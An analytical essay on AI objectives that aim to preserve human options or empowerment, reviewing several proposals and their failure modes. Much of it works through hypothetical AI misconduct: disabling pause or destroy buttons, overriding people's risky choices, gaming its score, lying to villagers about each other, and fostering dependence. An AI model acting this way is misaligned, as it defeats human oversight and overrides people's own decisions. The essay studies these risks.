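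Learned values could get the woman her painkiller, but the AI would no longer be goal-agnostic about pain. It would also have to decide how many options, measured in bits, a person may lose for a year without pain. And the things people value for their own sake aren't all short-term. Chronic pain can last for decades, and many people want a lifelong friendship for more than the influence it brings. The AI would therefore need learned values for the distant future too. Cannell trusts them least there, because people's values change and errors in modelling them compound. Byrnes thought these were the values that determine whether the future is worth having.

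*A Fair Objective* mentions a similar compromise, in which the AI starts out ignorant of people's goals and gradually gives more weight to the goals they seem to have. Since nearly everyone wants to avoid pain, painless versions of goals would soon count for more. But the faster the AI learns, the closer this compromise comes to an assistance game, and the more it shares the problems of inferring what people want.

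### Listing what people are entitled to

Another solution is to state which abilities everyone should have. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) does this using the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. The approach assesses people's lives by what they are really able to do and be. It also inspired goal-attainment power.

In London and Heidari's model, what people can do depends on their resources, their own characteristics and the society around them. For example, an older woman can read books of her choice only if there is a library she can get to, she has learned to read, and no social norm keeps her out. All the ways of living she could achieve make up her freedom. Her *real freedom* includes only those that meet a minimum level of each of Nussbaum's ten central capabilities:

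- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation
- relationships with other species
- play
- control over one's environment

London and Heidari then set two conditions for how an AI may affect someone. It must leave her at least one way of living that meets every minimum, and an option at least as good, by her own considered values, as each of the best lives open to her before. They call an increase in freedom that serves neither the minimums nor her life plans a "weak" benefit. Their example is a smart speaker that saves someone from reaching for their phone.

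The main advantage over counting options is that gains can't always make up for losses. If an AI gives a woman thousands of new options but leaves her no way to live in adequate health, it breaks the first condition. Under goal-attainment power, enough extra options would outweigh the damage. The list also gives an AI a reason to treat pain that endangers her health or emotional life, even if the drug halves her other options. The second condition would still protect her if she were a surgeon who couldn't operate while taking it.

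People remain free not to use their capabilities. Someone who can rest may decide to work long hours because the work fulfils them. The list guarantees access to things like health and play, so, like Heitzig and Potham, it doesn't treat comfort itself as an end. A patient who can get pain relief still has that capability even if they never take it.

The formal version also has gaps. London and Heidari write that the most important help raises people above a minimum they couldn't reach before. But their formula for such help requires that the person already has a life meeting every minimum, which the AI then improves. This excludes anyone who starts without one, such as a patient whose health is below the minimum whatever she does. The first condition doesn't cover her either, and they add only that an AI shouldn't further reduce her access to basic capabilities. They lower the minimums for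 people with disabilities so profound that they could never reach the usual level. For simplicity, though, the model covers only adults who can make their own decisions, so it doesn't directly address infants or many people with severe cognitive disabilities.

A list also assumes that people with very different ideas of a good life can agree on the basic abilities they need to pursue one. Someone must choose the entries, set a minimum for each, and decide how to score a real situation on an ability such as affiliation. These judgements require the deep understanding of meaning that Heitzig and Potham hoped to avoid relying on. The second condition requires even more, since the AI must know what the person values after careful thought. London and Heidari offer the model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and developers. They don't propose to automate these judgements, and they expect serious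 ethical and technical difficulties if anyone implements the model in code.

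## When would the AI protect people's options against their own wishes?

An AI that keeps people alive and healthy for the sake of their options has the same reason to do so when they object. People often give up options on purpose, for example by making promises, having children, climbing dangerous mountains or moving to places with no phone signal. If the AI's score falls whenever someone does this, the AI has a reason to prevent it, which would be paternalism even though the AI has no view about what is good for anyone.

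### Having options and governing one's own life

In a chapter of *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin asked whether more choice is always better. The course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* give the usual argument that it is: nobody has to take an extra option, so it can't hurt people who don't want it, and it helps people who do.

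Dworkin thought this was false. One of his examples is prenatal testing. Where doctors can detect Down's syndrome before birth and the law permits abortion, having a child with the condition becomes a choice. Parents can decline the test, but people can then ask them why they did, which nobody could do before the test was available.

Goal-attainment power does account for one drawback of a long menu, which is that people make more mistakes. Suppose a woman is 21 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any given alternative. By the formula in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, at ζ = 2, her power peaks at 2.46 bits with 20 options and falls to 1.61 bits with 100. The AI would therefore shorten a 100-option menu for her. But the parents aren't confused about their options, so this adjustment doesn't help them.

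Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without going to them. He gave up nearly all his options for a while, but he was still autonomous by Dworkin's definition.

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous life needs an *adequate* range of options. He imagined a man trapped in a pit, who can make only trivial choices, such as when to eat and sleep, and a woman on an island with a fierce animal, whose choices are all about escaping it. More choices of the same kind wouldn't help either of them. Someone who already has a good mix of large and small choices may lose little by closing some of them.

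*Do we have too much choice* lists Dworkin and Raz among philosophers who seem to assume that expanding choice matters only up to a level not far above what well-off people in rich liberal countries have today. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall argues that the aim should be the best range of options, and that even an adequate range requires more than people usually think.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, defines empowerment in a way closer to Dworkin's autonomy. A person becomes disempowered to the extent that, among other things, her value judgements stop being authentically her own. An AI that substitutes its own value judgements for hers therefore risks disempowering her, even if it is trying to help. By this standard, a hermit who chose solitude after careful thought can be fully empowered, and an AI that steers a woman away from the mountains to preserve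 her options may disempower her.

An AI with a choice-preserving objective would support some of the commitments people make. A mortgage binds a couple for 25 years, but it also gets them a house, because the bank wouldn't lend to people who could walk away. A monastic vow may bring no new options, and giving up the old ones is part of its purpose, so the AI would count it as a loss.

### How the time horizon changes the answer

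Suppose a woman has 10 bits of power in an ordinary year. An Antarctic expedition would give her 1 extra bit for one year, with a 1% risk of death. If the AI adds up bits over time, it compares a gain of 1 bit-year with an expected loss of 0.1 bit-years (1% of 10 bits) for each year it counts. The gain and the loss are equal if it counts 10 years. If it counts 40 years, the expected loss is 4 bit-years and the AI objects, but if it counts only 5, the loss is 0.5 and the AI helps her.

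If the AI counts the years a person has left, it will be more protective of the young. It would object to a healthy 40-year-old going on the expedition but would help an 85-year-old with five years to live to go. It would also be more protective of people with more options. Someone with only 2 bits a year would lose 0.8 bit-years over 40 years, so the AI would let her go.

The table applies the same sum to other decisions, with invented figures. It leaves out any options that a child would have.

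| Decision | Effect on her yearly bits | Net effect over 5 years | Net effect over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the expedition | +1 for one year, with a 1% risk of death | +0.5 | −3 |
| Study medicine | −2 for four years, then +1 | −7 | +28 |
| Have a child | −1 for 18 years | −5 | −18 |
| Live alone in the mountains | −4 for good | −20 | −160 |

The AI would support the expedition only with a horizon below 10 years and the medical degree only with one above 12, so no single horizon would make it support both. It would not support the choices involving the child or the mountains at any horizon.

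Counting bits only up to an adequate level would help with some of these decisions. If the AI ignored everything above 9 bits, it would not count having a child as a loss. But it would then oppose the expedition at every horizon, because it would give the extra bit no value, while death would still remove 9 bits a year.

An AI that objects to the expedition might only say so, or it might stop her from going. Stopping her also removes an option, but the objective gives that option very little weight. If her 10 bits come from 1,024 goals that she could certainly reach, removing one of them reduces the total by about 0.0014 bits, which adds up to 0.056 bit-years over 40 years. Keeping her at home prevents a loss of 3 bit-years if she would otherwise have gone. Stopping her therefore scores better whenever the AI thinks there is more than about a 2% chance that she will go.

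*A Fair Objective* predicts something similar for self-harm, though without a formal analysis. The AI would give someone the means to harm themselves only if it believed they most probably wouldn't use them. It would therefore tend to withhold those means from the people most likely to use them.

As with the risky operation, the paper's own formula is much more cautious than a plain sum of bits. A year with 10 bits adds about 0.001 to the total that the AI tries to keep low, and a year in which she is dead adds 1. The expedition can lower the total by at most 0.0005, while the 1% risk of death raises it by about 0.01 for every year counted. An AI using this formula would object to the expedition even if it looked only one year ahead.

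### The dispute over fences, drugs and the wish to die

Many of these problems came up in the comments on Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. One reader pointed out that sensible safety measures reduce people's options. A fence at the top of the stairs prevents people from jumping down, and limits on the sale of dangerous drugs prevent people from buying them. Cannell replied that these are trade-offs within empowerment, since death, disability and addiction take away far more options than a fence does, and that a person can gain power by ruling out a drug in advance.

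The reader answered that a perfectly rational person wouldn't need the fence. The AI must model how people go wrong to see why the fence helps, and he thought this was most of the difficulty of alignment. Cannell disagreed, arguing that a small child doesn't understand what the fence is for, so the AI should use its own better model of the world to work out what would keep the child's options open.

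This argument is convincing for a child who doesn't know about the danger, but less so for a mountaineer who knows the risk and accepts it. If an AI is allowed to overrule anyone whose model of the world is worse than its own, a sufficiently capable AI is allowed to overrule every adult. *A Fair Objective* avoids this step by modelling people's mistakes directly, but an AI using its formula would still oppose the expedition even if the mountaineer had made no mistake.

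Another commenter thought that people sometimes want to commit to a decision and its consequences even if doing so reduces their power. His examples were tourists on a deep-sea submarine trip and protesters who let others tie them to a tree. Cannell thought the submarine trip was an exchange, because the tourist gives up money and gets knowledge and a good story to tell. On this view, the AI would have less reason to help someone who wanted to make the trip and never speak of it.

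The sharpest disagreement was about people who want to die, because the AI would try to keep them alive regardless of their wishes. One commenter added that the problem goes beyond death, since the AI would resist any choice that left her with fewer options than she could have had. She thought the AI had failed if she had to overpower it or negotiate with it to get something she might legitimately want. Cannell replied that nobody would need to negotiate, because an AI that maximises people's power would try to give them more control, including over the AI itself.

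Cannell also regarded preventing suicide as a test that the proposal passes. He imagined a happy man, Bob, who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray causes a small tumour in his brain. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, and even with it he would probably choose a cure over death. Another participant replied that several countries permit euthanasia and that it is sometimes the right choice.

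Bob's case shows why an AI should look for a cure before accepting that someone wants to die. It doesn't settle what the AI should do when a patient is dying and nobody can relieve their suffering. The example also puts Bob's earlier wishes ahead of his current ones, which is reasonable when a tumour caused the change but would be worrying if a religious conversion had.

Steiner feared that the AI would remove every practical difference between him and a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. Cannell rejected this, but partly accepted a milder version, that the AI would "erase all practical differences between you and the maximally longtermist version of you". He said the AI would have no reason to change anyone's long-term values, but might have reason to change how much they discount the future.

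Even that change could be large. In a reply to *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”* (2023), Cannell wrote that agents that don't discount the future are "in some sense indistinguishable", because they all begin by taking control of the universe.

*Reaction* considers someone who wants to go into exile in the mountains, and suggests that an AI should protect the diversity of states in the universe over the very long run. Such an AI could not rule out that the exile would turn out well for everyone, so it would tolerate choices that looked less than ideal. But this tolerance comes from the AI's uncertainty, and would shrink as the AI got better at predicting what people do in exile.

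### Asking again, then obeying

*A Fair Objective* shows that the same kind of AI can defer to a person in a simpler situation. The person wants the AI to do either A or B, but gives the wrong order 10% of the time. Before the first order, the AI commits to acting only after it receives the same order *k* times in a row. If any of the *k* orders disagree, the process starts again.

With *k* = 2, both orders are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. They disagree the other 18% of the time. Each order takes one step, and the person's discount factor is 0.99, so her capability for the goal she wants is

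(0.99² × 0.81) / (1 − 0.99² × 0.18) ≈ 0.964

The denominator accounts for all the times she might have to start again. The same formula gives the other scores in the table.

| Consistent orders required | Capability | Chance that the AI finally does the wrong thing | Average number of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 10% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 1.2% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.14% | 4.1 |

So the AI asks for one confirmation and then obeys. Requiring a third order would prevent most of the remaining mistakes, but they are already so rare that preventing them isn't worth the extra delay. An AI that maximised plain channel capacity would have no reason to ask for confirmation, because that measure doesn't account for human error.

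The number of consistent orders the AI should require before obeying depends on how often the person errs. If she errs 1% of the time, the AI should obey her first order, and if she errs 30% of the time, it should require three. At 48% the best number falls to two, because her orders are almost random and asking for more mostly adds delay.

This kind of check respects people's decisions, since it is only meant to find out whether they gave the order they intended. But it works only if the mistakes are independent slips. A person with an addiction may give the same order three times and regret it every time.

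The result also assumes that the AI cares only about the person's power at the moment of choosing and doesn't mind whether she picks A or B. An AI that looks further ahead has another reason to delay an irreversible action, since she can still change her mind until it acts. *A Fair Objective* argues that the AI will eventually obey, because otherwise she couldn't reach her goal. That argument is much weaker when the goal is one of a thousand and reaching it might kill her. The AI that objected to the expedition would have no reason to commit to obeying a confirmed order to book it.

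### Why the AI would accept a pause button but not a destroy button

Someone who finds an AI too paternalistic might want to switch it off. *A Fair Objective* considers an AI that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each working button adds 1 bit to the person's power, because she can decide whether to use it. But the rest of her life gives her only *x* bits of power while the AI is out of action, compared with *y* bits while it is helping her.

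Whether the AI enables the pause button depends on how often it expects her to use it. For large *x* and *y*, the paper finds that the button is worth having roughly when

*p* × γ × (*y* − *x*) < 1

where *p* is the probability that she pauses the AI at each opportunity, and γ is now the AI's own discount factor. With *y* = 100, *x* = 90 and γ = 0.99, the paper's more exact calculation gives a limit of about 1 in 11. If each step is a day, someone who wanted one day a week without the AI would exceed this limit, and the AI would disable the button. The more useful the AI is, the lower the limit becomes.

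Destruction is permanent, so the AI is much less willing to allow it than a pause. With the same figures and few pauses, the AI in the paper's approximation disables the destroy button unless the chance that she presses it is below about 1 in 1,000 per step. If the AI adds nothing to her power, *x* and *y* are equal, and it can tolerate a higher chance of a pause or destruction.

These limits are probably too generous, because the proof doesn't use the paper's objective. The proof assumes that the harm from having few options falls as a power of the number of bits. In the paper's objective, with its parameters set to 1, the harm halves with every extra bit. Ten bits of lost help then make each paused step 1,024 times as bad, and the limit for the pause button drops from about 1 in 11 to about 1 in 1,000. The AI would still prefer pausing to destruction, but it would tolerate very little of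 either.

In both versions, people keep the button only if they rarely press it. This is a weak safeguard if they want to pause the AI because it is wrong about their interests, since the AI itself estimates how much they would lose without its help. The button matters even more if the AI's power is growing.

### Could designers make the AI less paternalistic?

With a shorter horizon, the AI would let the woman go on her expedition, but it would also discourage her from studying medicine and ignore dangers beyond the horizon. A short horizon can also make an AI interfere more. Cannell describes an experiment in which an AI helper with a short planning horizon blocked the way into a narrow tunnel that led to a reward, because there were few options inside the tunnel. With a longer horizon, the helper moved out of the way.

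*A Fair Objective* argues that an AI able to make binding commitments should commit to whatever it would have done anyway, because people plan better when they can predict what the AI will do. If the AI would have stopped the woman from going on the expedition, committing to this would let her know in advance, but she still couldn't go.

The claim that this is the best commitment also seems too strong. In the earlier example with two unlabelled buttons, the AI's best plan without a commitment is to always do A, which gives 0 bits. Committing to that plan still gives 0 bits, while committing to a different task for each button gives 1 bit. The proof does show that committing to the original plan is no worse than making no commitment.

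The same paper sketches a more promising version, in which a person has several buttons that each bind the AI to a different plan. The AI chooses plans that together cover as many of her possible goals as they can. One button could commit the AI to helping with the expedition even if it would otherwise object. But the sketch assumes the AI gives most weight to her immediate power, so it also relies on a short horizon.

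Protected rights would limit the AI more directly. *A Fair Objective* defends its strong protection of the least powerful by appealing to minimal individual rights. But its formula protects an amount of power, and the AI would protect that amount even from the person herself. An ordinary right leaves a decision to the person who holds it. Designers could forbid the AI to obstruct certain decisions, such as where to live, whether to have children and which medical treatment to accept, even when obstructing them would raise its score.

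I think this is the best remedy for the mountains and the monastery, but it requires someone to write the list, and it would sometimes make the AI stand aside while a person ruined their life. It would also have to cover persuasion, because an AI forbidden to lock the door might still talk someone out of leaving. Cannell expects that an AI could fairly easily use "clever words" to influence people towards greater future power.

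The last remedy is to let the AI form beliefs about what people want and give those goals more weight. Suppose the AI gives half of the total weight to the expedition and divides the rest among the woman's other goals. Permanently closing off the expedition would then lose 1 bit every year, or 40 bit-years over 40 years. Keeping her at home would save only 3 bit-years, so the AI lets her go.

But the same weighting would protect an addict's access to a drug, since the addict's behaviour also suggests a very strong wish. To treat the two differently, the AI would need to know whether each person, on reflection, accepts the wish. It could ask, and someone recovering from addiction could tell it to refuse her later requests, as Odysseus told his crew. If she was sober a year later and wanted to cancel that instruction, the AI would have to decide which of her two wishes to follow.

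## How could an AI score well without leaving people freer?

An AI that keeps a mountaineer at home protects options she has, but an AI could also raise its score without protecting anyone's options. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well on the written objective while defeating its purpose. It can happen without bad intent if an AI searching for high scores finds a way to get them that its designers didn't foresee.

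*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes empowerment as a measure of AI agents' capability, but acknowledges that optimising for it can encourage gaming. It recommends also using task results and explicit safety checks. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise don't claim that empowerment, goal revelation or goal-attainment power is a safe objective by itself.

An AI could game these objectives by producing noise that counts as freedom or by changing what people want. It could also exploit the number of options, people's reports of how free they feel, errors in its own models, people's beliefs about one another, or their dependence on it.

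### Flooding people with choices

An AI that maximises channel capacity scores higher with every extra option, however confusing the choice becomes. If 100 options lead reliably to 100 different outcomes, the capacity is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, even if nobody could find the right option.

Heitzig and Potham instead model a person who is *e*^β times as likely to choose the option she wants as any given alternative. The rationality parameter β is 0 for someone who chooses at random, and it is higher for people who make fewer mistakes. With *k* options, her chance of choosing the one she wants is

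*C* = *e*^β / (*e*^β + *k* − 1)

If each option achieves a different goal, her power is log₂(*k* × *C*^ζ), which is highest at roughly

*k* = (*e*^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

For β = 2 and ζ = 2, this gives about six options.

| Options | Chance of choosing the one she wants | Goal-attainment power (bits) | Channel capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
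| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 | 6.64 |

With 41 or more options, she scores lower than someone who has no choice at all. The AI therefore has a reason not to flood her with options, but it could still shorten the menu in a way that doesn't help her. Suppose she is equally likely to want any of the 100 options, and the AI keeps six without knowing which one she wants. There is a 6% chance that the one she wants is among them, and a 60% chance that she gets it if it is, so she gets it about 3.6% of the time. Shortening the menu raises the AI's score by more than 2 bits but cuts her chance of getting what she wants almost in half, from 6.9% with the full menu.

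The short menu scores better because, when ζ = 2, a few fairly reliable options score higher than many unreliable ones. As ζ approaches 1, the highest-scoring menu grows without limit.

Sorting the options would help her more than removing them. Suppose the AI arranges the 100 options in ten groups of ten, and she chooses correctly 45% of the time both when she picks a group and when she picks an option within it. She then gets what she wants 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 20% of the time. Ignoring the delay, her power is about 2.05 bits, so an AI that can sort the options has much less reason to remove them.

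### Asking people how free they feel

Asking people is a more direct way to find out whether they are freer. *Freedom Is All We Need*, a forum post by someone who isn't a professional AI safety researcher, bases an objective on this. Each person has a score from 0 to 1 for how free they feel, and the AI maximises the total. The author argues that people can't list all their values but feel less free when something stops them from acting on those values.

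The author wants it to be harder for an AI to fool people than to help them. Making someone a great taco, for example, should be easier than making a mediocre one and persuading them that it's great. Feelings of freedom may not pass this test. An AI could need weeks of letters to get a woman out of her lease, but it might make her feel free within an hour by giving her a drug. The author concedes that an AI might raise the scores through persuasion, drugs or brain implants, or by manipulating the votes in which people report how they feel.

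The post's account of freedom suggests another way to game the score. It says people feel restricted only when something stops them from doing something they want to do and otherwise could. The author can't levitate, for example, but doesn't feel restricted, because levitating is impossible. An AI with the goal of keeping people out of a valley might therefore get a better score by destroying the road than by closing it.

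To prevent secret tampering, the author would require the AI to answer every question truthfully. People could ask whether it was drugging them or had put them in a simulation, and their scores would drop if it said yes. But this works only if somebody asks, and people who feel very free have little reason to. The rule also permits persuasion that uses only true statements.

The author suggests protecting the votes with a score of zero for anyone who doesn't vote or who votes under coercion. The AI would then gain nothing by silencing unhappy people. But it would lose points whenever someone ignored the survey, so it would have a reason to pester them. The author accepts that rules such as honesty are hard to specify and that an AI could game them too.

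The way the AI combines people's scores also creates problems. As the post notes, an AI that maximised the average might not cure a sick person who feels unfree, because that person's death would raise the average. An AI that maximised the total could raise it just by increasing the population. One commenter also suspected that, even without any gaming, people asked how free they feel would report how satisfied they are.

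### Errors in the AI's own models

The AI calculates goal-attainment power from its world model rather than from what people report, so any error that makes people look more capable will raise the score without helping them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* warns that "convenient" but inaccurate models and goal sets could lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour.

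Suppose a woman's rationality parameter is 2, but the AI's model of her uses 4. The AI will offer her 54 options and calculate that she has 3.80 bits of power. She actually has −0.31 bits, less than if she had no choice.

An AI that influences its own training data could benefit from preserving such an error, for example by recording only the decisions she gets right. Random errors can also cause trouble, because an AI that compares thousands of plans and picks the one with the highest estimated score will tend to pick one it has overestimated.

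Heitzig and Potham also let people's rationality vary with the situation, which gives the AI a reason to create conditions in which they decide well. With six options, raising the rationality parameter from 2 to 3 increases a person's power from 1.09 to 1.94 bits. The AI could achieve this by letting her sleep before she decides, but it could get the same score by testing her judgement only on easy decisions.

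Sometimes the model allows several predictions about the same person. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe someone who can repeatedly choose between a rewarding action and one that leads to a dead end. If the model predicts that she will choose well later, choosing well now looks more valuable, so the model predicts that she will do that too. A pessimistic prediction supports itself in the same way. With a rationality parameter of 0.275 and a discount factor of 0.99, their equations have three solutions, in which she chooses well about 73%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time. (The paper prints lower figures, but these solve its equations.) An AI free to choose among these predictions would score best with the highest one.

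An AI could also raise the score by editing the list of goals. Suppose a woman is certain to reach 32 of the 64 goals on the list if she tries, and has a 10% chance of reaching each of the others. At ζ = 2, her power is about 5.01 bits. If the AI replaces the 32 hard goals with variants of the easy ones, her score rises to 6 bits. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a companion manuscript examines how an objective of this kind can be gamed through its own set of goals. Making every possible state a goal would remove the list, but an AI could still alter the score if it could change how its world model divides up states.

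Predictions can also change what they predict. If an AI expects a man to miss a deadline, it might not prepare the forms he needs, causing him to miss it. *A Fair Objective* suggests that counterfactual questions might help, such as asking the model what he would do if nobody acted on its prediction. This stops the prediction from confirming itself. But the AI still has to act on some prediction, so it also needs to predict the effects of doing so.

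Records of what people actually achieve could expose some of these errors. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check that compares how often people achieve the goals they pursue with how often those goals would come true by chance. If people succeed 60% of the time and the chance rate is 10%, then their goals and the outcomes share at least

0.6 log₂(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.9) ≈ 1.08 bits

of information, and the people have at least that much empowerment. If they succeed 95% of the time with goals that would come true 90% of the time anyway, the figure is only 0.02 bits. An AI would therefore gain very little from adding goals that are almost bound to come true. But the check requires a record of what people were trying to do. If that record comes from asking them, an AI could try to influence their answers.

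### Should the AI always choose the highest score?

No check will catch every error, so Heitzig and Potham have the AI maximise its score only softly. It favours actions with higher scores but doesn't always choose the highest. In *A Fair Objective*, the probability of an action is proportional to

2^(β_r × *Q*)

where *Q* is the action's estimated long-term score in bits, and β_r determines how strongly the AI favours high scores. At β_r = 1, each additional bit makes an action twice as likely, and at β_r = 5 it makes it 32 times as likely.

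Suppose the AI can choose among 21 actions. Ten are helpful and score 3 bits each, and ten are harmful and score 0. The last is also harmful, but an error in the model makes it appear to score 5 bits.

| β_r | Overrated action | One of the ten helpful actions | One of the ten actions known to be harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 4.8% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 1 | 26.2% | 65.6% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 61.2% | 38.2% | 0.6% |
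| 5 | 99.0% | 1.0% | almost 0% |
| Always the highest score | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At β_r = 5, the value Heitzig and Potham used in a small simulation, soft maximisation offers almost no protection against an error this large. At β_r = 1 it offers more, but 8% of the time the AI then takes an action that it rates as harmful. The risk also accumulates over repeated choices. If the AI makes this choice once a day at β_r = 1, it has a 95% chance of taking the overrated action at least once within ten days. If the harm is irreversible, soft maximisation may therefore only delay it.

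Soft maximisation guards against errors in the AI's estimate of the score, so it also doesn't help when the estimate is correct but the objective is wrong. In a comment on Cannell's post, Stephen Zhao argued that human empowerment is not safe to maximise, probably even if it is carefully defined. He cited an experiment in which an AI co-pilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When its designers gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, the co-pilot tended to override the pilot and hover, because a craft in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground.

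*A Fair Objective* also mentions using human power as a limit. The AI would do what its user asked, as long as it didn't expect total human power to fall in the long run. It would gain nothing by pushing its estimate of people's power ever higher, which removes much of the incentive to exploit errors in that estimate. But an overestimate could still make a harmful action look acceptable, and in some situations no action may satisfy the limit.

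### False beliefs that help people cooperate

Goal-attainment power discourages an AI from deceiving people about how to get what they want. But *A Fair Objective* predicts that the AI might deceive people about one another when the truth would make it harder for them to achieve their goals.

Suppose ten people fish in a lake, and two of them always take too much. Each of the other eight keeps to a limit only if she believes that at least eight of her nine neighbours do too. At most seven ever will, so if everyone knows the facts, all ten overfish and the fish stock collapses. But if an AI falsely tells the eight that everyone else is keeping to the limit, they will too. The lake can survive two people overfishing, so the lie prevents the collapse.

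Say each of the ten people has 4 bits of power when the lake is healthy and 1 bit when it is empty. The AI tries to keep the sum of everyone's 2^(−*I*) low, where *I* is a person's power in bits. The lie reduces that sum from 10 × 1/2 = 5 to 10 × 1/16 ≈ 0.63.

Heitzig and Potham aren't sure this behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases total human power. But the lake stays healthy only as long as nobody finds out, so the AI also has a reason to stop the neighbours from comparing their catches. And the eight can't decide together what to do about the two who overfish, because they don't know about the overfishing.

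To discourage such lies, *A Fair Objective* suggests a penalty for the difference between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the AI's model predicts. Each of the eight believes all her neighbours keep to the limit, when only 78% do. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is about 0.12 bits for each person, or 0.97 bits in total. The lie improves the AI's total by about 4.4, so the AI will still lie unless the designers multiply the penalty by more than about 4.5.

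With a large enough penalty, the AI would have to save the lake honestly, for example by persuading the two to take less. Heitzig and Potham also expect the penalty to encourage the AI to share its model of human behaviour with people. But the penalty doesn't cover lies about anything else, such as the number of fish or the AI's own plans. It also assumes that the AI's model is correct. If the model is wrong about how the neighbours behave, the AI has a reason to convince people of the same error.

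### Options that people have only through the AI

When an AI calculates what a person can achieve, it includes its own help. A goal the person can reach only because the AI would do the work counts as much as one they could reach by themselves.

For example, an AI might either run a woman's finances or teach her to run them herself. If it runs them, she has 10 bits of power while it is working and 2 bits if it breaks down. If it teaches her, she has 8 bits with its help and 7 without. An AI that maximizes her power and never expects to break down will run her finances, leaving her dependent on it.

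An appendix to *A Fair Objective* suggests making the AI plan as if it might stop working. Designers would add a fixed failure rate to the world model, higher than the rate at which the AI discounts the future (more than 1% per step at a discount factor of 0.99). The AI couldn't lower this failure rate by protecting itself better or being optimistic about its reliability.

Even a small failure rate can change the AI's decision, because its objective gives so much weight to situations in which people have little power. Under the formula used for the lake, the AI will teach her if it expects to be out of action more than about 1.2% of the time, or four days a year. If it took a plain average of her bits, it would teach her only if it expected to be out of action more than 29% of the time.

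If the AI turns out to be reliable, this protection leaves her with 8 bits of power in years when she could have had 10. It also works only if the world model correctly predicts how well she would manage alone, including what she would forget after years of leaving everything to the AI.

The AI's own power may grow as well. In an example from Heitzig and Potham, an AI does research and tells people what it finds, but only the AI can understand and use some of the findings. If people gain 1 bit of power and the AI gains 10, the objective counts only the 1 bit. *A Fair Objective* calls it debatable whether this is a problem, as long as human power is growing too.

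Under this objective, the AI evaluates people's options on the assumption that it will keep following its current policy, so any power it gains looks like power to help. But if its policy is flawed, or someone else takes control of it, the AI could use the same power against people.

The appendix also suggests that the AI plan as if it might permanently turn hostile and start minimising human power. Suppose that with full access to a woman's bank account, door locks and medical records, the AI could give her 10 bits of power, but if hostile could leave her with 0. With limited access, it could give her 9 bits, or leave her with 6 if hostile. By the same formula, the AI will choose limited access if it expects to be hostile more than about 0.1% of the time.

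This directly addresses the AI's growing power, because a hostile version would inherit whatever the AI had acquired. If a hostile version couldn't disable the button for destroying the AI, this also gives the AI a reason to let people destroy it, which it would otherwise usually prevent.

But to plan this way, the AI has to work out how a hostile version of itself could do the most damage, and designers may not want a capable system to have such plans ready. The method also assumes that the AI starts with a sound objective and an accurate model. If either is wrong, its estimates of what a hostile version could do may be wrong too.

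## What happens when one person's options limit another's?

An AI that gives one person more options may take them from someone else. Suppose a home robot finds boxes piled against a man's front door and moves them down the corridor, where they block his neighbour's door and trap her inside. If the robot's objective counts only his options, its score goes up because he can now leave, and her loss doesn't lower it.

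Software can cause the same conflict. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. The assistant doesn't have to be designed to do this, or have any information about what the others want.

### Helping a user at a bystander's expense

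Yang and colleagues simulated such conflicts on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. Two simulated people, a user and a bystander, each walk towards their own goal square. Whenever one of them reaches their goal, that person scores a point and gets a new goal elsewhere. An AI assistant learns by trial and error to help the user, and its objective does not include the bystander.

One version of the assistant pursues the goal it infers the user has. Another maximises a simplified form of the user's empowerment. For each first move the user could make, the researchers simulate three steps in which all other moves are random. They then calculate how much information the first move gives about where the user ends up. They don't search for the most informative mix of moves, which calculating channel capacity would also require.

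The researchers calculate the bystander's empowerment the same way, add it up over time, and compare the total with the bystander's total alongside an assistant that acts at random. If the trained assistant leaves the bystander with less, it has disempowered the bystander. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each set of abilities.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's inferred goal |
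|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant that affected bystanders purely by chance would disempower them in about half of the layouts. Figures near 50% therefore mean little without the size of the losses. The differences between the two objectives are better evidence. In the same layouts, these differences are small when the assistant can only push or pull adjacent boxes, but large when it can do more.

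Yang and colleagues suspect the goal-pursuing assistant freezes the bystander because it treats the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant already assumes the bystander moves at random, so it has less reason to stop them. They also suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without obstructing the bystander, which would explain the fall from 56% to 31%.

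They also prove a general condition for disempowerment. Suppose an assistant makes ten more moves that help the user and hurt the bystander than a random assistant would, and each takes at least 0.2 bits from the bystander. If everything else the assistant does gives the bystander at most 1.5 bits, the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits overall. This result is close to simple arithmetic, and it doesn't predict how often an assistant will make such moves.

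In the layouts with the worst disempowerment, the researchers looked at what the assistant actually did:

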